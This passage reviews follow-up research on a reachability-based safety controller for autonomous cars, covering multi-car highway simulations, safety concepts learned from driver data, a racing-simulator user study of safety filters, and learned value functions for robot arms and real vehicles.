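V measures only distance, so a state that could lead to a 10 cm overlap at high speed scores better than one that could lead to a 30 cm overlap at walking pace, although the second collision would probably do much less harm. Leung and colleagues suggest scoring collisions by severity, for example by using negative kinetic energy, but they did not build or test this version. The controller would try to minimize severity, so it would prefer slow impacts or "glancing blows" between cars moving at similar speeds in similar directions. X1 has about 63 kilojoules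 of kinetic energy at 8 m/s and 16 at 4 m/s, so halving its speed before an impact would remove three-quarters of that energy.

They also question how MPC+HJI chooses among safe commands. It picks the one that best tracks the planned path, which may no longer make sense once the human has done something unexpected. If the plan was to pull in front of a driver who has just sped up, following it as closely as safety allows could leave the car beside a gap that has closed. Leung and colleagues suggest using the planner's predictions to choose a better fallback, such as dropping back and trying again behind the other car.

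## What later studies did with the idea

*Infusing Reachability-Based Safety into Planning and Control for Multi-agent Interactions* (Wang, Leung and Pavone, 2020) used V in the planner as well as the controller, because a car is more likely to have a good fallback if its planner keeps it out of dangerous situations. The paper also extended the controller to traffic with many cars.

### Several cars at once

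If the robot car has other cars close in front, behind and on both sides, its controller may have no safe command left when one of them swerves. The planner therefore has to keep the car out of that position.

Wang and colleagues calculated V separately for the robot and each of the other cars, and added the lowest value to the planner's reward:

R_total = 0.9 R + 0.1 min_j V_j

Here R rewards the robot for driving fast and keeping to the left lane, and penalises collisions. V_j is the value for car j. The extra term discourages dangerous positions without ruling them out. The controller then selects the command closest to the planned one that satisfies the safety constraints for every car whose V is at or below the buffer. If no such command exists, it allows some violation and penalises the largest.

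They also changed what V measures, so that a state counted as unsafe when the cars were closer than the distances required by Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), published rules that leave a car enough room to stop if the one in front brakes hard.

They tested the method in a highway simulation with 100 other cars, running each combination of planner and controller 20 times for 30 seconds each. The other cars followed standard models of traffic flow, so none of them tried to cause a collision with the robot. The results below include the share of time in which a collision was at least three seconds away if both cars kept their current speed.

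| Planner | Safety controller | Mean speed (m/s) | Mean acceleration (m/s²) | Time at least 3 s from a collision | Time the controller intervened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without V | None | 28.1 | 0.39 | 50.2% | 0% |
| Without V | Switching | 21.1 | 5.94 | 99.6% | 51.7% |
| Without V | Minimal intervention | 21.0 | 3.47 | 99.9% | 63.2% |
| With V | None | 22.6 | 0.42 | 95.6% | 0% |
| With V | Switching | 21.9 | 1.27 | 100% | 9.5% |
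| With V | Minimal intervention | 22.0 | 1.15 | 99.9% | 18.1% |

With both planners, minimal intervention was gentler than switching and similarly safe, which agrees with the X1 trials. Compared with switching, it lowered the mean acceleration by 42% when the planner didn't use V, but by only 9% when it did. Adding V to the planner made a bigger difference. Under minimal intervention, it cut the mean acceleration by two-thirds, so most of the smoothness in this simulation came from avoiding trouble early.

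Minimal intervention also activated more often than a switching controller with both planners, probably because it leaves the car near the buffer, while switching moves the car away.

Using the same measure of danger in the planner and the controller also seems to help. When Wang and colleagues kept V in the planner but based the minimal-intervention controller on the RSS rules, the controller intervened 57.5% of the time and the mean acceleration rose to 2.79 m/s². They suspect that the two parts kept working against each other.

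The study has some weaknesses as a test of the original method. Its measures estimate how close the car came to danger, but the published results don't include a collision count. Its switching controller also discouraged sudden changes in steering, which made it a milder baseline than the one on X1. V considers only one other car at a time, so the theory guarantees only that no V will fall as long as some command satisfies every constraint.

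### Questioning the worst-case driver

All these calculations assume that the other driver is trying to crash. Leung, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Data-Driven Synthesis of Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts*, treat this assumption as one choice among several. They define a safety concept as a rule that gives a measure of how safe a situation is and the set of actions allowed in it. They show that the equation for V can express several existing safety concepts if the assumptions about the two cars change:

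- **Worst case:** the robot tries to avoid a collision and the other car tries to cause one.
- **Forward reachable sets:** both cars try to collide, which is why this approach rules out so much.
- **Safety Force Field, a concept from NVIDIA:** each car carries out some manoeuvre that brings it to a stop, and the state is unsafe if any pair of these manoeuvres leads to a collision.
- **Constant motion:** both cars keep their current speed and steering.

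Leung and colleagues argue that a good safety concept should consider who is responsible for avoiding a collision, and in what context. For example, crossing into the oncoming lane is normally irresponsible but may be acceptable briefly if something blocks the road. They do not say which concept is best.

They illustrated responsibility with a car merging in front of a faster one. The driver already in the lane should not have to do as much to avoid a collision, so they reduced the faster car's steering and acceleration limits in the calculation. They also lowered the merging car's top speed. The resulting unsafe set makes the merging car responsible for leaving enough room. They chose these limits by hand and suggested that a program could learn them from data instead.

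Leung, Veer and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts from Demonstrations*, did this with the traffic-weaving data that had trained the original planner. They assumed that reasonable drivers never put themselves in a position where they cannot avoid a collision. To turn this into a rule, they started with an ellipse around the car:

b = (Δx / 5.4)² + (Δy / 2.4)² − 1

Here Δx and Δy are the distances in metres between the cars, lengthwise and sideways, and b is negative inside the ellipse. The rule limits how b may change. With the simple linear form they chose, it works out as:

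b̈ + (p₁ + p₂) ḃ + p₁p₂ b ≥ 0

The term ḃ is the rate at which b changes, and b̈ is the rate at which ḃ changes. Steering and acceleration affect b̈, so the rule limits which commands count as reasonable. Larger values of p₁ and p₂ allow a driver to approach faster and react later. The learning program looks for values that make the rule fit the recorded commands closely, without allowing much more than the drivers did.

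Leung and colleagues then recalculated V for a driver who attacks as hard as the rule allows. The rule involves both cars' commands, so they had to decide who was responsible for obeying it. In their version, the human chooses first and only has to leave the robot at least one command that satisfies the rule. The robot must then use such a command. They prove that the player who chooses first has the advantage under such a shared constraint, so this order is more cautious for the robot.

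The worst-case calculation classified 10.92% of the grid of states as unsafe. The learned limits moved 1.30% of the grid from unsafe to safe, about an eighth of the unsafe region. They also moved 0.15% from safe to unsafe, which can happen because the rule restricts the robot as well as the human.

These percentages are shares of grid points, not measures of how often drivers encounter those states, so a small change could still matter. In one example, the robot travels at 18 m/s and the other car at 25 m/s. Under the worst-case assumption, the unsafe region includes cars alongside in the next lane, but the region is much narrower with the learned limits. In the X1 trials, by contrast, two cars side by side at 8 m/s started outside the unsafe region. The worst-case assumption may therefore be much more restrictive on a highway than it was on the test track.

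However, the learned limits made little difference when Leung and colleagues applied them to recorded traffic on the US 101 highway in Los Angeles. The lowest V was −0.37 with the learned limits and −0.38 without them, and the fifth percentiles were 0.23 and 0.24. Both versions rated some moments as unsafe, although the recordings contained no collisions. Leung and colleagues did not test the learned limits in a controller driving a car.

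The learned limits also weaken the guarantee, which no longer holds if a driver breaks them. The original controller was designed to handle this kind of driver. The problem is worse because the data came from a simulator that discouraged reckless driving. Leung and colleagues suggest adding a separate program to detect unusual behaviour, but by the time it does, the car may already be in a state that is safe only if the other driver is reasonable.

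Leung has continued to work on what people consider safe. The Robotics and Automation Society of the engineering association IEEE interviewed Leung in March 2026 for *Karen explores how humans and robots can safely and effectively interact*. In the interview, Leung says that safe behaviour "depends on context, social norms, and personal preferences", and that robots should make people feel safe as well as behave safely.

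A five-year award from the US National Science Foundation supports this work. In a University of Washington news story, *Karen Leung wins NSF CAREER Award to build autonomous systems*, Sprague (2025) quotes Leung as wanting systems that "learn from this complexity while still being transparent" about their safety decisions. Sprague, rather than Leung, describes traditional approaches as either too conservative or too optimistic. Leung does not discuss the X1 controller or reject worst-case analysis in either piece.

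### How other researchers responded

*Safety with Agency*, by Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), criticises the worst-case assumption more directly. It lists the original paper among early methods that guard against worst-case human decisions, and warns that doing so may make robots too conservative. It also cites that paper as an example of a planner that anticipates what its safety filter will do, although this better describes the later planner by Wang and colleagues.

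Their own experiment supports the case for gentle intervention. They asked 83 people to drive in a realistic racing simulator. A switching filter took over at the last moment for 29 of them. Another 29 had a filter that limited how fast V could fall and changed the driver's commands as little as possible. The other 25 had no help.

The gentler filter was active for 30.3% of the driving time, compared with 19.7% for the switching filter, but its changes to the steering and pedals were smaller, averaging 0.184 compared with 0.305 on the study's scale. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern. Drivers with the gentler filter also felt more in control, rated the drive as smoother and were more satisfied. They had far fewer failures than drivers without help, but the two filters did not differ statistically significantly in safety.

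This is stronger evidence about how people experience a safety filter than X1's acceleration scores. However, it comes from people whose own driving was corrected, not passengers in a self-driving car, and the simulator did not move. The two filters differed in both how early and how strongly they acted, so the study can't show which difference mattered more.

Oh and colleagues did not treat the rival car as an attacker when they trained V, because guarding against a rival that might swerve into the driver at any moment would have made side-by-side racing, and therefore overtaking, impossible. This weakened the safeguard against the other car. Neither filter produced a statistically significant reduction in collisions.

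Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) are more favourable in *DualShield*, citing the original paper as a successful combination of reachability analysis and MPC, and as support for using backward reachable sets in interactive driving. Like Wang and colleagues, they use V both to guide the planner and to filter its commands. Their planner is a diffusion model, which starts with random sequences of commands and gradually refines them.

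They simulated a small-scale car making a U-turn in front of two oncoming cars. Each oncoming car could give way, ignore the turning car or accelerate to compete for the space. The turning car completed all 100 trials without a collision, in 4.7 seconds on average. An earlier method by Borquez and others, which used the same V with a switching filter, also avoided every collision, but it completed only 80% of the trials, took 7.4 seconds and drove much more jerkily. The two methods used different planners, so the filter alone may not explain the difference.

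Yang and colleagues also made the worst case easier to handle by assuming that the other cars could turn at no more than 10° per second, while the robot could turn at 60° per second. Each planning step took 0.78 seconds on average, although the simulation advanced only 0.1 seconds at a time, so the program would have to run much faster to control a real car.

### Learned value functions

Yang and colleagues kept the calculation manageable by using a simple five-state model. Their grid had about 41 million points, four times as many as X1's, but took only about three hours to compute. The model lets the robot change its turning rate instantly, so it doesn't account for the steering delay that caused trouble on X1.

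For models with more states, researchers can train a neural network to approximate V, as Sahin and colleagues did. One common method samples many states and adjusts the network until its output nearly satisfies the equation for V.

*NeHMO* (Chen, Kingston and Qureshi, 2026) used this method for robot arms. It mentions the original paper only in passing, as an example of using V in trajectory planning, but its results show that learned value functions can handle two arms with six joints each, a system with 12 states. A grid with only nine points per state would need about 280 billion points, far more than the original method could handle.

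Chen and colleagues tested their method on 100 simulated tasks with two identical arms. It succeeded in 92% of trials and led to collisions in 2%. In the rest, the arms got stuck without colliding. Their paths were about 27% longer than those of a planner that controlled both arms together, but that planner had a 14% collision rate. Chen and colleagues attribute much of the extra length to planning for the worst case, an effect that X1's efficiency scores could not measure.

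The method was much less reliable when the other arm made no attempt to avoid a collision. In a set of deliberately difficult tasks, the collision rate was 6% when both arms used the method and 39% when one of them moved recklessly. Some of the collisions in the second case may have been unavoidable, since the reckless arm could hit the other arm's fixed base.

A learned V can also be badly wrong. When Chen and colleagues used an earlier training method with the same planner, the arms collided in 34% of trials, as often as when the arms ignored each other. The researchers improved on this by building the arms' geometry and symmetry into the training. But they could compare the network with a numerical solution only for systems with three or four states, because no practical solver can handle 12 states.

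Researchers have also applied learned value functions to real cars. In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a six-state V, covering both collisions and loss of stability, on data from more than 300 avoidance manoeuvres by professional drivers. They used it to train a driving program, which learned to avoid states from which the car might soon become unsafe.

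Jiang and colleagues tested the program on a production car travelling at about 15 m/s on a slippery surface. It steered around a stationary obstacle more gently than a more conventional planner and MPC controller, with a maximum steering angle of 5.0° instead of 11.3° and a maximum sideways speed of 0.67 m/s instead of 1.24 m/s. This shows that a learned V can help on a real car at nearly twice the average speed of X1's faster trials. But the test had no second driver and, like the X1 table, treated the steering angle as a command rather than part of the state.

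Neural networks have therefore made it possible to handle more states, but without the formal guarantee. Oh and colleagues trained a network with 133 inputs, and they acknowledge that the guarantee depends on whether the learned function is valid, which they did not set out to prove. Chen and colleagues list the loss of the guarantee as a limitation and suggest checking the network after training, or using conformal prediction, a statistical method that could use test samples to choose a safety margin. A statistical margin would allow some chance of error, which the original theory does not. On X1, however, the car's slow steering and the coarse grid had already undermined the guarantee, so a learned V with a more accurate model of the car could still be safer in practice.
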